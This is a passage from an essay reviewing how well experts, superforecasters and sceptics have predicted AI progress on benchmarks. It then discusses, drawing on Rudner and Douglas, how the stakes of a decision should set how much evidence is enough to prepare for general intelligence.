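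Experts underestimated progress again in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each. The forecast was too low, but the jump in score came from only three or four more correct answers and exaggerates how much the models improved.

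Some recent forecasts missed by less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies Cybench, a cybersecurity test, as the exception among the questions it reviewed, because the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. Others had expected developers to keep quiet about high scores because they might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

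### Forecasts that were too high

Supporters of rapid progress have also made inaccurate predictions. The AI Futures Project graded the detailed predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months.

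One of the measures, how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, is hard to observe. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project wrote that its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high, so the grade was arguably too harsh. The slower pace hasn't led the team to expect a long delay, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) slightly shortened its timelines.

The predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay have had mixed results so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades three of the main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as wrong. These are one person's grades, but the post states in advance what evidence would change each of them, so readers can check later whether the grader kept to those criteria.

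A review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. One explanation is that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. The reviewer was cautious about this explanation because it isn't clear how some of the other indicators relate to progress in AI.

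Given this record, it is unwise to assume that the next benchmark will stay difficult for long. The record gives less support to the strong claim, because many of the surprising scores came from new training methods, as with MATH.

### What a sceptic should predict

Sceptics should meet the same standard by naming the premise that fails and predicting, with a date, something that supporters don't expect. The claim that "deep learning is hitting a wall" does neither, because its defenders can always redefine "wall" or "deep learning".

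In a January 2022 interview, LeCun made an admirably specific prediction, although he gave no date. He said that a model trained on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He was denying the bridge premise, because he thought nobody writes such things down. ChatGPT could answer questions like this by the end of that year.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the first exam within three months. Dreyfus's doubts about computer chess also fared badly, but sceptics deserve some credit for making claims that can be refuted.

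Marcus graded himself more kindly in 2024, when he reviewed about twenty claims from his 2022 essay and marked none of them wrong. One concerned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had projected in 2016 that deep learning would replace radiologists. Marcus wrote in 2022 that it hadn't replaced a single one, and in 2024 that this was still true. Hinton's enthusiastic projection had clearly missed. But many of Marcus's other claims described existing systems, such as that they often make stupid errors, and a description can easily stay true when it has no date or threshold. He also wrote that self-driving cars had still had no commercial rollout, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

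His dated predictions are more useful. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten GPT-4-level models, no massive advance, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about GPT-5, which didn't appear until August 2025, but OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 is hard to reconcile with his prediction of no massive advance. His forecast was more accurate about pretraining, the method he had been criticizing, than about the field as a whole.

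Brooks has kept one of the most careful records. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions with dates, and he has reviewed it every January since. He expected a widely recognized "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that it had arrived in 2023 with ChatGPT and similar models. But these models are deep neural networks, so his prediction was right only on a loose reading of "beyond deep learning".

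A commenter on Astral Codex Ten claims that predictions that a trend will stop have a much worse record than predictions that it will continue. The comment includes no tally, and a fair one would be hard to make. Someone who predicts every year that a trend will continue is right 20 times and wrong once if it lasts 20 years, but the wrong prediction may be the only one that matters to a person who has just built a factory relying on it.

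For the strong claim, a sceptic who denies the continuation premise could predict that a run with ten times the compute of any run in the fit will miss the forecast loss by more than 0.1. A sceptic who denies the bridge premise could accept the loss forecast but predict that the same model will still fail at a particular kind of unfamiliar problem. Unlike a general argument about ladders, these results would show which objection was right.

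### Enough to believe, enough to prepare

How much evidence is enough also depends on what people will do with the conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued this in 1953 in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it must be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

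Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for forecasters, and many of them follow it. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make before they state a conclusion. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous risks overregulating a harmless chemical, while counting them as healthy risks exposing people to a dangerous one. Researchers who fit scaling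 curves make comparable decisions when they exclude unusual runs or choose a formula with a floor.

In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't take the place of evidence. Someone who fears general intelligence can reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence than an investor would want. But neither that person's fear nor the investor's hope makes general intelligence more likely to arrive.

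A simple calculation shows how far the two thresholds can differ. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if general intelligence arrived. It is worth buying if the probability of arrival is above 1/50, or 2%. Now suppose a developer is considering a $600 billion training run that will return $900 billion if it produces general intelligence and nothing otherwise. This is worth doing only if the probability is above 600/900, or 67%. Someone who put the chance at 33%, as in the example with five premises, should buy the precaution and refuse the investment. (The calculation becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the damage enormous, because small errors in the probability then decide everything.)

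The two decisions also concern different claims. The developer is betting on one method, so the strong claim matters to them. A government has to prepare for general intelligence from any method, so showing that pretraining alone will fall short would remove only part of its reason to prepare.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat forecasts of general intelligence as scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest timing each measure according to the relevant evidence. Help for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, while security measures should follow what AI systems can do. They recommend choosing in advance which events would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research.

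Such triggers work only if they leave enough time to act. If a trigger comes one year before the danger and a safeguard takes three years to build, waiting for the trigger means facing the danger for two years without the safeguard. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available.
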